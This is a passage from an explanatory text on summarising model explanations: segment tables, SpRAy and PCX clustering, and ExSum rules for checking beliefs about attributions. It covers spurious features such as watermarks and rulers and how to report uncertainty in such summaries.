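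Six explanation methods gave similar rankings for the Chihuahuas, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can mislead a reviewer into thinking the rankings are right. They ranked a missing segment last in their diagrams, so a part that the segmentation model finds in most photographs will rank well with any explanation method. They therefore printed the relative ranks and the number of photographs beside each segment.

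The next test used photographs of people in action. The training photographs showed each activity in a typical setting, with climbers on rock walls, divers under water and anglers beside water, while the test photographs showed other settings. Hinns and Martens trained one network on the original training set. For a second, they added some of the test photographs and varied the images by cropping and flipping them. Across three activities and two networks, the person was the most influential segment in only one of six summaries. In the second network, the person mattered more for all three activities than in the first, and rock, water and sea generally mattered less. A reviewer with only one model couldn't make this comparison, but would still notice "rock" above "person" in the table for climbing.

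In the most informative test, they trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses, varying the share of zebra photographs in each training set that had a watermark in a random corner. They then made the tables from a test set in which every zebra photograph had a watermark, and compared the networks' accuracy with and without the watermarks.

The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15 per cent of the training zebras had one. Accuracy remained fairly stable up to 25 per cent, so the fault was visible in the tables before it was visible in the accuracy figures. Every network was tested on the same photographs, so the watermark's rise in the ranking must come from a change in the networks. This is encouraging because in earlier experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps often highlighted a hospital tag that the model did not use.

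However, the ranking was a poor guide to how serious the fault was. Beyond 25 per cent, the watermark's average rank only moved from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy between the test sets with and without watermarks grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every other picture as a horse. A reviewer who sees a watermark near the top of a table should therefore remove it from some pictures and count the predictions that change.

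The test also gave the method two advantages that a reviewer may lack. Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of segments, in place of "neck", and every test zebra had a watermark. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for the typical parts of a zebra will get stripes and hooves, not a watermark. The segmentation model can also choose the segments itself, which might reveal an unsuspected watermark, but Hinns and Martens did not test this in their watermark experiment.

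A table takes much less labour than SECA. The computer makes one map and one segmentation per photograph, and a person writes and checks the list of names. With twelve parts for each of ten bird species, that list has at most 120 names, however many photographs there are. But the result depends on the segmentation model finding the right things and labelling them correctly.

### Grouping maps that look alike

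Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires no names at the start. It usually works with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP begins with the model's score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share $R(x_i)$, and the shares add up to the score:

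$$f(x) = \sum_i R(x_i)$$

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how SpRAy turns such maps into groups. For the gila woodpecker, the steps would be:

1. Compute a map for every photograph that the model classified as a gila woodpecker. If the maps came from several classes, the groups might simply be the classes.
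2. Reduce the maps to a lower resolution, which saves time and can make the result more robust.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and lines connect it to the maps most like it.
4. Use the graph to describe each map with a few numbers, so that maps in the same well-connected part of the graph get similar numbers.
5. Run a clustering program on these numbers, or plot them and look for clusters by eye.
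6. Open the photographs in each cluster and work out what they have in common, paying special attention to clusters that are small or far from the rest.

In step 3, each line gets a weight that depends on the difference between the two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The analyst chooses $\sigma$, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, two maps have a similarity of 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

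Step 4 gives spectral clustering its name. The program collects the weights in a matrix $S$, puts the sum of each row on the diagonal of a second matrix $D$, and calculates

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

It then takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds one number per map, so each map is now described by $k$ numbers instead of thousands of pixels. If the graph had two parts with no lines between them, two eigenvectors would separate the parts perfectly, because all the maps in one part would get the same pair of numbers. Real graphs have some lines between the parts, so the separation is less sharp.

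Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten zeros. Half of the zeros were red, and the remaining zeros and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clear clusters. The model had recognised the zeros in one cluster by their colour and those in the other by their shape.

The best-known discovery made with SpRAy concerns horses in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. About 20 per cent of the training pictures of horses had a photographer's watermark, and a model had learned to use it as a sign of a horse. The watermark received high relevance in similar places, so the maps for these pictures looked alike and SpRAy grouped them. Someone who opened the grouped pictures together could see that they shared the watermark.

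A reviewer might also have found this watermark by chance. If a fifth of the pictures have one, a random sample of ten will contain two watermarked pictures on average, and only 11 per cent of such samples will contain none. But the reviewer might dismiss a single highlighted corner as noise, while a whole group of them is hard to ignore. SpRAy should be more valuable for rarer faults, if it can find them.

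### Grouping by what happens inside the network

SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, so two maps count as similar when the highlights are in the same place. Hinns and Martens expect a watermark that appears in different corners to produce a separate cluster for each position. Cacti in bird photographs would be even harder to group, since they also vary in size and shape.

An extension of SpRAy avoids this by comparing relevance inside the network. As LRP works back from the score to the pixels, it also assigns relevance to the channels of each layer. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. The program keeps only the highest relevance in each channel, which discards the position. Each photograph then has a list of numbers, which might be high for spines and low for feathers wherever the cactus appears in the picture.

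Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared the two versions on photographs of skin lesions. Some showed the rulers doctors use to measure lesions. The researchers also added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to 20 per cent of the melanoma photographs. Both versions grouped the photographs with the circle, which always surrounds the lesion in the same way. Only the version that used internal relevance grouped the photographs with rulers, which were scattered among the others in the pixel-map analysis.

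Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) fits a Gaussian mixture model to the lists of internal relevance, describing the photographs of a class as a mix of several bell-shaped clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical way the model arrives at the class. For the gila woodpecker, one prototype might have high relevance for the pattern of the back and another for cactus spines. A reviewer can look at every prototype, including the most common ones, and not only at photographs that differ from the rest.

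This matters because a fault is not always unusual. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings of patients diagnosed with an enlarged left ventricle. SpRAy grouped the altered recordings together, but the group was too large to stand out. PCX showed that relying on the noise was one of the model's main strategies for that diagnosis. They also brightened 10 per cent of the chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. Both methods made this fault easy to see, although a mask could not have marked it because the brightness affects the whole picture.

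They also tried grouping neurons by how the model uses them, instead of grouping pictures. This revealed the rulers too, but did not clearly show the brightened X-rays. Every fault they considered showed up with at least one method, though no single method was best for all of them. However, they had planted these faults or already knew about them, and someone reviewing an unfamiliar model does not have that knowledge. They note that an unusual group may instead reflect a valid but rarely used way of reaching a diagnosis, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether it is a fault.

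A simpler method of grouping uses the network's activations without calculating relevance at all. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, 90 per cent of which had a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network was right 96.5 per cent of the time on similar pictures and 54 per cent of the time when the colours were random. The researchers sorted the activations into two or three clusters at each of four layers, and gave each picture a "path", the list of clusters it passed through. Three paths covered nearly all of 10,000 pictures:

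| Pictures on the path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

The two large groups roughly match dogs and cats, but the first includes 52 cats. All but two of the patches in that group were blue, so at least 50 of those cats had a blue patch, and the network had treated them like dogs. Kroeger and Bindschaedler could make this comparison because they knew the colour of every patch. A reviewer would first have to notice the patches, which is easy here but much harder with, for example, a slight difference in colour between two hospitals' images.

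### How hard it is to find the right groups

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a much harder test. They wanted to compare methods for repairing faulty models, and most of these methods require knowing which images contain the spurious feature. They tried to identify these images with the version of SpRAy that uses internal relevance.

The experiments used five collections of images, four of them in two versions. Each version had 1,000 images in two classes. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of the images in each class shared the same value of the spurious feature, leaving ten exceptions per class. For example, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most unsmiling faces had a faint one. In the asymmetric version, one class had ten exceptions and the other was split evenly between the two values. The fifth collection, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural imbalance and larger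 groups.

The table lists the smaller groups that SpRAy returned and how many of the images in them belonged there. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Images | Spurious feature | Images in the smaller groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | brightness of the background | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | brightness of the background | 9 | 9 |
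| Smiling faces, symmetric | boldness of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | boldness of a watermark | none usable | – |
| Tissue samples, symmetric | colour typical of a hospital | 11 in one class, none usable in the other | 8 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | colour typical of a hospital | 11 | 9 |
| Blond hair, both versions | gender | none usable | – |
| Follicles | size of the follicle | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

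(The text of the study names the symmetric smiling faces as a failure in one place, but its tables give results for them.)

SpRAy worked well on the squares, which are simple artificial images, but its results on the other collections ranged from fair to useless. The result for watermarked faces is especially disappointing because SpRAy's original success was detecting a watermark. Of the 30 unsmiling faces it picked out as having a bold watermark, only six had one.

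For most of these collections, the models' faults were severe enough to be worth finding. The model for the symmetric smiling faces was right 94 per cent of the time on validation images with the same imbalance, but 51 per cent on a balanced test set. Delzer and Bender suspect that ten images were too few to form a recognisable pattern. Every face also had a watermark, and only its boldness varied. Both conditions make the task harder than with the horses, where a fifth of the pictures had a watermark and the rest had none.

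Automatic clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender had to plot the results in two dimensions and draw the cluster boundaries by hand. They tried several layers, plotting methods and settings, and the choice of layer made the biggest difference. For the squares, a middle layer gave clearer groups than a late one, while a late layer was better for most of the others. Maps that looked sensible to a person did not necessarily lead to good groups, and some poor-looking maps led to very good ones.

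All this tuning lets the reviewer's expectations influence the summary again. Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for, so they could recognise a good plot. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results. A reviewer who expects to find a cactus group can also go through dozens of plots until one seems to show it, just as a developer can try 30 versions of a saliency map and print the best.

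A reviewer looking for unsuspected faults would have wanted to know about two of the failures. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images with a black bar, which by chance occurred in only one class. In the hair collection, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions because they were looking for the hospital and for gender. The reviewer would still have to test whether the model uses the bar or the background colour, for example by adding a black bar to images of the other class, and would still have missed the fault that the researchers had planted.

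### Choosing between counting and grouping

Counting works better when the reviewer can name the feature beforehand. He can compare the number for the cactus with the number for the bird, and repeat the measurement after the developer retrains the model. But he can find only the features on his list. If the list contains only parts of birds, even a perfect segmentation model will produce a table of bird parts, and the reviewer may conclude that the model under review has learned to recognise birds.

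Grouping can reveal a feature that nobody would have put on a list, such as the black bar. It can also handle brightness and colour, which have no outline. But a person has to interpret each group and, like the annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, may find a meaningless pattern. A reviewer who opens ten woodpecker photographs from one cluster may notice that most were taken in bright sunlight, which could be equally true of the other clusters. Viewing them mixed with photographs from other clusters, without knowing which are which, would help the reviewer find out.

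The two approaches also work well in sequence. Pahde and colleagues start from a group that contains a suspected feature, such as the ruler, and train a simple classifier to separate the internal activations of these images from those of images without it. This gives a direction $h$ in the space of activations, and every other image $x$ with activations $a(x)$ gets the score

$$s(x) = h^{\top} a(x)$$

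A person inspects the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and trains the classifier again. This procedure revealed rulers and pacemakers in images that earlier annotators had labelled as having none. The score measures whether the feature is present, not whether the model relies on it. A reviewer who has found a cactus group can use the same procedure to collect the other photographs with cacti, then measure how much of the highlighting falls on the cactus in photographs that weren't used to form the group.

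## Turning an impression into a measured rule

After reading a table of image parts or looking through a few clusters, a reviewer usually forms a general belief, such as "the model mostly relies on the bird". He may feel equally sure of it after six maps or six hundred, and the belief doesn't specify how often it is true. To measure this, *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) introduces ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), a method in which the reviewer writes the belief as a rule that a program can check against the explanations of a whole test set.

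Zhou and colleagues compare this to the way people judge a model's accuracy. If a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, people count its results over a test set and arrange them in a confusion matrix. They don't conclude from one correct answer that it recognises favourable reviews, because a model that guesses at random also gets a single review right half the time. Yet the same people may see from an explanation that the word "memorable" counted strongly in one review and conclude that the model relies on positive words in general. Zhou and colleagues knew of no equivalent of the confusion matrix for such conclusions.

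### What a rule contains

ExSum works with explanations that give each part of an input a number, called its attribution. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments the parts are words, but they could also be segments of a picture. In the film-review model, a positive attribution means the word pushed the prediction towards "favourable". The researchers scaled the attributions to between −1 and 1.

A rule $r = \langle a, b \rangle$ has two parts:

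- $a(u)$ is 1 if the rule applies to the word $u$ in its sentence, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $b(u)$ is the range in which the rule predicts the attribution of $u$ will lie.

"Positive words matter" becomes a rule once you specify which words are positive and how high their attributions should be. An example is "Words with a sentiment rating above 0.64 have an attribution between 0.48 and 1."

Both parts of a rule can depend on context. A rule might apply only to words in long sentences, or only where the model gives its top class a probability of 60 per cent or less. The predicted range can depend on other attributions, as in "the first word has a higher attribution than any other word in the sentence".

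One rule usually describes only one kind of word, so the reviewer combines several into a rule union. If two rules apply to the same word, the reviewer can give one precedence or require the word's attribution to lie in both ranges. Under the second option, if verbs should have attributions between −0.4 and 0.4 and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, a strongly positive verb should have an attribution between 0.3 and 0.4. Zhou and colleagues used only precedence in their experiments. They recommend adding a last rule that applies to every word the others leave out.

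### Coverage, validity and sharpness

ExSum gives each rule three scores. All three use a random word $U$, chosen by drawing a sentence and then a word from it, and the word's attribution $e(U)$.

Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies:

$$\kappa(r) = P\big(a(U) = 1\big)$$

Because every sentence is equally likely to be selected, a word in a five-word sentence counts four times as much as a word in a 20-word sentence.

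Validity is how often the rule is right when it applies:

$$\nu(r) = P\big(e(U) \in b(U) \mid a(U) = 1\big)$$

Validity alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that predicts "between −1 and 1" is always right. The third score, sharpness, therefore measures how much the rule commits itself to:

$$\sigma(r) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[P_E(b(U)) \mid a(U) = 1\big]$$

Here $P_E(b(U))$ is the share of attributions in the data, across all words, that fall in the predicted range. (The full definition excludes the exact value that the word received, so that a rule isn't penalised just because many words have an attribution of zero.) The range from −1 to 1 contains every attribution, so its sharpness is 0.

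The quantity $1 - \sigma$ is the validity the rule would reach if each word's attribution were drawn at random from the whole data set. It serves as a chance level, and validity means little unless compared with it. If a rule covers every word and predicts the same range for all of them, its validity equals the chance level, however wide the range is. Such a rule describes how attributions are spread but not which words matter.

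### What "memorable" revealed about other words

Zhou and colleagues' main example is RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained further to classify sentences from film reviews. It is right 95.6 per cent of the time. The explanations come from SHAP, which in one favourable sentence gave "memorable" the highest attribution, 0.48, and "for" an attribution of −0.02. A reader could easily come to believe from this that strongly positive words contribute a lot and that stop words, common words such as "the" and "of", contribute almost nothing.

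The dataset includes a sentiment rating for each word, so a program can find every word rated more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless" and "charming". These words make up 1.6 per cent of the total. If "memorable" is typical, they should all have attributions of at least 0.48.

| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
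| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The first rule makes a very narrow prediction that is nearly always wrong. It has a little truth in it, since attributions this high are about 15 times as common among very positive words as among words in general. But "memorable" was an extreme case, and 97 per cent of the words that should have resembled it did not. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the rule has to allow for any attribution from slightly negative to the maximum, a range that also contains 71 per cent of all attributions.

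The belief about stop words held more often, but only 64 per cent of stop words had an attribution between −0.05 and 0.05. More than a third had an influence the reader would not have expected.

The chance level also matters when testing a model for gender bias. Zewe's (2022) MIT article, *Unpacking black-box models*, describes how someone who suspects such bias could write one rule that male pronouns contribute positively and another that female pronouns contribute negatively. If both rules have high validity, the model is probably biased. In the film-review model, however, about 60 per cent of all words had an attribution above 0.01, so a rule that male pronouns have positive attributions could reach 60 per cent validity even if the model treated them like any other word.

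### One, ten or thirty explanations

Few people generalise from a single sentence if they have time to read more. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated reviewers who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explanations, chosen at random or by submodular pick. They wrote formulas for three ways of drawing general conclusions:

- Belief-guided reviewers start with an expectation and adjust it to what they see. For positive words, they calculate the average sentiment rating and the average attribution in the sample, then predict that words above the first average are also above the second. For stop words, they average the range they expected, −0.05 to 0.05, with the range they observed.
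- Quantile-fitting reviewers have no expectation. They collect the attributions of all positive words or all stop words in the sample, and predict the range that remains after removing the top and bottom 5 per cent.
- Word-level reviewers make a separate rule for each word they have seen, with a margin of 0.03 on either side of the observed attributions.

The researchers checked the resulting rules on 1,910 sentences they had set aside. The table gives validity in per cent, and the figures for the random samples are averages over five draws.

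| Rule | 1 random | 10 random | 30 random | 1 by submodular pick | 10 by submodular pick | 30 by submodular pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63 | 71 | 66 | 72 | 61 | 64 |
| Belief-guided, stop words | 58 | 56 | 57 | 45 | 47 | 50 |
| Quantile-fitting, positive words | 45 | 75 | 82 | 63 | 78 | 88 |
| Quantile-fitting, stop words | 73 | 84 | 86 | 63 | 72 | 82 |
| Word-level | 41 | 68 | 78 | 51 | 66 | 73 |

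With one random explanation, the result depended heavily on luck. The validity of the quantile-fitting rule for positive words had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across the five draws.

With ten explanations, only one combination passed 80 per cent: quantile fitting for stop words with random sentences. Stop words are the easiest case because they make up about half of all words. Ten 20-word sentences contain around 100 stop words but only about 20 positive words. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so a range fitted to 20 values is too narrow. Submodular pick did worse on stop words because it selects for variety and so under-represents common words. In the earlier test with two text classifiers, people only had to notice which features occurred, not how strongly each one usually counted.

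The belief-guided rules hardly improved with more explanations. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the average attribution, but it doesn't correct a false belief, and many words with above-average sentiment had below-average attributions. For stop words, the expected range of −0.05 to 0.05 was right 64 per cent of the time by itself, but validity never exceeded 58 per cent after that range was averaged with the observed one. The averaging must have cut off values that the original range allowed, so the formula caused some of the failure.

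Zhou and colleagues take these results as a sign that a strong prior belief can lead to incorrect conclusions, but their sharpness figures suggest a milder reading. With ten random explanations, the belief-guided rule for positive words had 71 per cent validity against a chance level of 48, while the quantile-fitting rule had 75 per cent against 68. The belief was too strong, but it was also more informative about positive words than the safer rule. Even the one combination that passed 80 per cent validity was only 9 points above its chance level of 75.

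### Construction and evaluation sets

The formula guarantees that the word-level rules are right for every word in the sentences they were made from. When the rules were made from 30 random sentences, their validity fell from 100 per cent on those sentences to 78 per cent on new ones, and they covered only half of the words in the new sentences. There were also more than 500 rules, often with very different ranges for similar words, so nobody could have made sense of the list.

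To avoid being misled in this way, Zhou and colleagues divide the test data in two. The reviewer uses the construction set to find ideas, write rules and adjust their ranges as often as he likes. He uses the evaluation set only to measure the finished rules. Developers take the same precaution when they test a model on data it wasn't trained on. The reviewer needs it because any adjustment that raises the score on explanations he has already seen may fit an accident of those explanations.

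A second experiment used LIME to explain a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers wrote 11 rules using 500 examples from the test data and evaluated them on about 40,000 others. They also used a program to generate more than 2,000 rules, one for each word, and adjusted the width of the ranges until the two sets of rules had nearly the same sharpness.

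| | 11 written rules | Over 2,000 word rules |
|---|---|---|
| Validity, construction set | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Validity, evaluation set | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Coverage, evaluation set | 100% | 82.3% |

The automatic rules looked slightly better on the construction set but were clearly worse on new questions, and they did not cover words that had not appeared before.

One of the written rules concerns words that occur in both questions. Zhou and colleagues expected a word and its match to have similar attributions. A margin of 0.07 was enough for 90 per cent validity when the model predicted that the questions had different meanings, but the margin had to be 0.18 when it predicted that they meant the same. A reviewer who opened a few explanations might notice that matching words tend to have similar attributions, but would probably not notice how much the similarity depends on the prediction.

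### Nine rules for the film-review model

Zhou and colleagues used a construction set of 300 sentences to write nine rules for the film-review model. They looked for words that no rule covered yet, described them by features such as sentiment rating and part of speech, and had a program adjust the predicted range to reach about 90 per cent validity. The table adds the chance level, calculated from the sharpness.

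| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("not", "no") | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% | 76.5% |
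| Words with no sentiment | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% | 68.6% |

On the evaluation set, the nine rules together had 89.4 per cent validity, but this is weaker evidence of understanding the model than it appears, because random attributions would have reached about 75 per cent. Most of the difference comes from a few kinds of word. The rules for negation and strongly negative words were far above their chance levels but covered less than 6 per cent of the text. The rules for stop words, words with no sentiment and weakly positive words covered 80 per cent, and none was more than 15 points above chance. For weakly positive words, the range had to extend from −0.11 to 1, so the model often treated such words as evidence against the film.

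Several of the rules corrected an earlier impression. While looking through explanations, the researchers saw that some actors' and directors' names had positive attributions, and planned a rule that names count in a film's favour. When they measured this, names were better described as having little influence either way, with 91 per cent of attributions between −0.06 and 0.1.

They also found that negative words had a more consistent effect than positive ones. Zhou suggests in Zewe's article that this may be because reviewers choose their words carefully to be polite when they criticise a film, but he did not test this. Stop words tended to receive positive attributions. The researchers trace this to SHAP, which measures a word's influence by hiding it. Hiding a stop word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the model tends to judge ungrammatical sentences more negatively. The stop word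 then appears to have supported a favourable prediction, although part of its attribution comes from the damage to the sentence.

The negation rule shows how much can depend on the target. It predicts attributions between −1 and 0.002, and is right 89.5 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent would have required raising the upper limit to 0.1, which would have reduced the sharpness from 65 to 11 per cent. Zhou and colleagues sensibly kept the sharper rule, but this means that the reviewer's judgement still influences the result even when a program does the fitting.

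### Why the ranges are so wide

Rules can be vague because the reviewer chose poor categories, or because the explanations follow no simple pattern. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (2023), illustrates the second possibility with two extreme cases. In the formula $y = 10x_1 + 5x_2 + 3$, the first variable is always twice as important as the second, so one explanation is enough to understand all the others. At the other extreme is a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of bits that nobody can trace back to the file. A program can correctly work out which output bits change when a particular bit of one file changes, but this explanation is useless for predicting what will happen with another file. Zhou places neural networks between these extremes.

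Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a mathematical reason for caution about single explanations. They start with all the functions a model might be computing and keep those that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, by a standard measure from learning theory. If we know only that the function is differentiable, a gradient at one point is not informative. Roughly speaking, a smooth curve can have any slope at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere. Gradients become informative if the function has no steep slopes or sharp bends, or if the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of the point.

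Their proofs concern data in tables, and they leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work. ExSum requires no assumption about the function, because it checks the rule on many actual explanations. But the result holds only for inputs like those in the test set. If no test photograph shows a woodpecker at night, checking a rule on the test set can't show how the model behaves at night.

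### The cost of writing rules

Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours on each set of rules, even with software that displays the explanations and adjusts the ranges. They also had to choose the features that describe each word. Sentiment ratings helped with film reviews, and whether a word had a match helped with pairs of questions, but neither would help much elsewhere. If the reviewer leaves out an important feature, the rules will be vague even if the model behaves regularly. Explanations that give each word its own number also make it hard to describe the combined effects of several words.

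If the explanations are unfaithful, a rule can be right about 90 per cent of the attributions and still wrong about the model.

The experiments on inspecting a few explanations involved no human reviewers. The formulas are plausible, but real people may remember exceptions, refuse to generalise from a case they notice is unusual, or not look for a general pattern at all. In the image experiment by Im, Zhou and colleagues, 38.9 per cent of the participants who had maps only for the training examples mentioned comparing new pictures with similar ones, against 5.6 per cent of those who had maps for every picture. The experiment did not use ExSum, so it can't show whether people would have done better with measured rules. Zhou argues in his thesis that realistic studies with users should be the definitive test of an explanation method.

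ExSum's published experiments with attributions all use text. In a smaller trial, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to whole sentences. They used a language model called Polyjuice to rewrite film reviews, and each rule predicted how the rewrite would affect the classifier's output. When Polyjuice changed a name, the output stayed within 0.05 of its original value 91.4 per cent of the time. When it negated a sentence, the researchers expected the prediction to flip, but it flipped only 30.4 per cent of the time. The classifier may not have been at fault, because Polyjuice often negated an irrelevant part of the sentence or produced nonsense, such as changing "Tailored to entertain!" to "No tails!".

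### A rule for the bird classifier

A reviewer can adapt the same steps to pictures, as in this example with invented numbers. After seeing six maps, the reviewer believes that the model attends more to the gila woodpecker than to the cactus, even when both are in the picture.

He calculates an attribution for each named part of a photograph as for a Segment Attribution Table, but keeps the sign. He then writes the rule:

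- $a(u) = 1$ if $u$ is the bird, the photograph also contains a cactus, and the model has classified it as a gila woodpecker.
- $b(u)$ is any value higher than the attribution of the cactus in the same photograph.

He tries out the rule on a construction set and settles details such as what to do when there are two cacti. Then he runs it once on an evaluation set of 500 photographs, each divided into four parts, which makes 2,000 parts in total. The rule applies to 40 of them, so its coverage is 2 per cent. In 14 of these 40 photographs the bird has a higher attribution than the cactus, which gives a validity of

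$$\frac{14}{40} = 35\%$$

Suppose that, on average, 15 per cent of all parts in the evaluation set have a higher attribution than the cactus in one of these photographs. The sharpness is then 85 per cent and the chance level is 15 per cent. The bird matters more than an average part of a picture, but the reviewer's belief is false in 26 of the 40 photographs.

Changing the rule to "the bird has an attribution above zero" could easily bring its validity to 90 per cent, but most other parts of the pictures might also satisfy it, which would make its sharpness low. The new rule would also no longer compare the bird with the cactus, as the original belief did. He would do better to keep the result and paste cacti into photographs of other birds, to test whether the model's predictions depend on the cactus as its maps suggest.

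## Checking and reporting a summary

A table computed from 1,000 maps looks more objective than six hand-picked pictures, so readers are less likely to question it. But someone still chose the images, the names of the parts, the explanation method and the formula, and any of these choices can hide a fault or suggest one that doesn't exist. Readers can often notice these problems if the reviewer publishes more than the scores.

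### Perfect scores from three images

Suppose a summary of the bird classifier reports that the model is right 100 per cent of the time when it relies on the sky, and that only three photographs support this figure. The lowest true accuracy that still fits the result reasonably well is the value of $p$ at which three correct predictions out of three would happen 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

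The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 29 to 100 per cent. With 30 correct predictions out of 30, it would run from 88 to 100. The uncertainty is just as large for middling scores. In the example from Balayn and colleagues, the model was right on five of the 20 images where it used the cactus, or 25 per cent, with an interval from 9 to 49.

Sorting the table by score makes the problem worse. If 30 rare features each appear in three photographs, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time with any of them, about ten will score 100 per cent by luck, because $0.7^3 = 0.34$. These ten will fill the top of the table. Readers should be suspicious when the best scores all have very small supports, or when the table gives no supports.

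The reviewer can print the support and the interval beside each score and collect more photographs for any rare feature that matters. Deleting all rows with low support would be a mistake, since one of them may contain a rare fault. He should also check for near-duplicates. Thirty photographs of one bird, taken seconds apart, provide little more evidence than one, but the usual formula for the interval treats them as 30 independent cases.

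### Averages that hide a subgroup

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, cite skin-cancer models that perform differently on photographs with and without doctors' ink marks. Imagine that a mark receives 60 per cent of the highlighting in 40 of 1,000 photographs and 1 per cent in the rest. The average is

$$0.04 \times 60\% + 0.96 \times 1\% = 3.4\%$$

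A reader who sees the average of 3.4 per cent will conclude that the mark hardly matters, and the median of 1 per cent helps even less. The standard deviation is 11.6 percentage points, more than three times the average, which shows that the figure varies widely between photographs. It is simpler to report how many photographs exceed some limit, such as "over half of the highlighting in 40 photographs".

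Breaking the average down by subgroup can also reveal the cause. If all 40 photographs came from a clinic that supplied 50 of the 1,000, the average for that clinic would be 48 per cent. This works only if somebody recorded which clinic each photograph came from. Otherwise, the reviewer can sort the photographs by the mark's share and open those with the highest shares.

Pooling can even reverse a comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied methods that search a language model for a circuit, a set of connections that supposedly produces some behaviour. A program turned each circuit into a short statement about the model, and Mahale counted how often two circuits led to different statements. Among circuits of equal size, this happened for 27 per cent of pairs of discovered circuits and 42 per cent of pairs of random ones. When all sizes were pooled, it happened more often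 for discovered circuits than for random ones, at 73 and 68 per cent. Very large random circuits had lowered the pooled figure for random pairs, because they touch every component of the model and so all lead to the same statement. A reviewer who compares two bird classifiers should likewise compare them within each species, in case one of them predicts some species more often than the other does.

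### What nobody named or photographed

A summary can report only concepts that somebody named and images that somebody included. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much this matters. They explained a single network, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, using two different probe datasets. A probe dataset is a collection of images with labelled concepts on which a program runs the model to compute the explanation. One of the methods looks for the combination of concepts that best predicts the model's output. Its top concepts for three of the scenes were:

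| Scene | With the ADE20k images | With the Pascal images |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network and the method were the same in both columns. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used a method that names neurons, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They suspect the mix of images is responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images.

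They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. That makes sense for describing how the model normally behaves, but a reviewer looking for spurious features also needs images that break the usual associations, such as hooded mergansers on land.

A summary can also include a concept that the model doesn't use in its decision. For "bathroom", another method listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise each of these, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises a bathtub and then infers a bathroom. The method may just have found things that tend to be in bathrooms.

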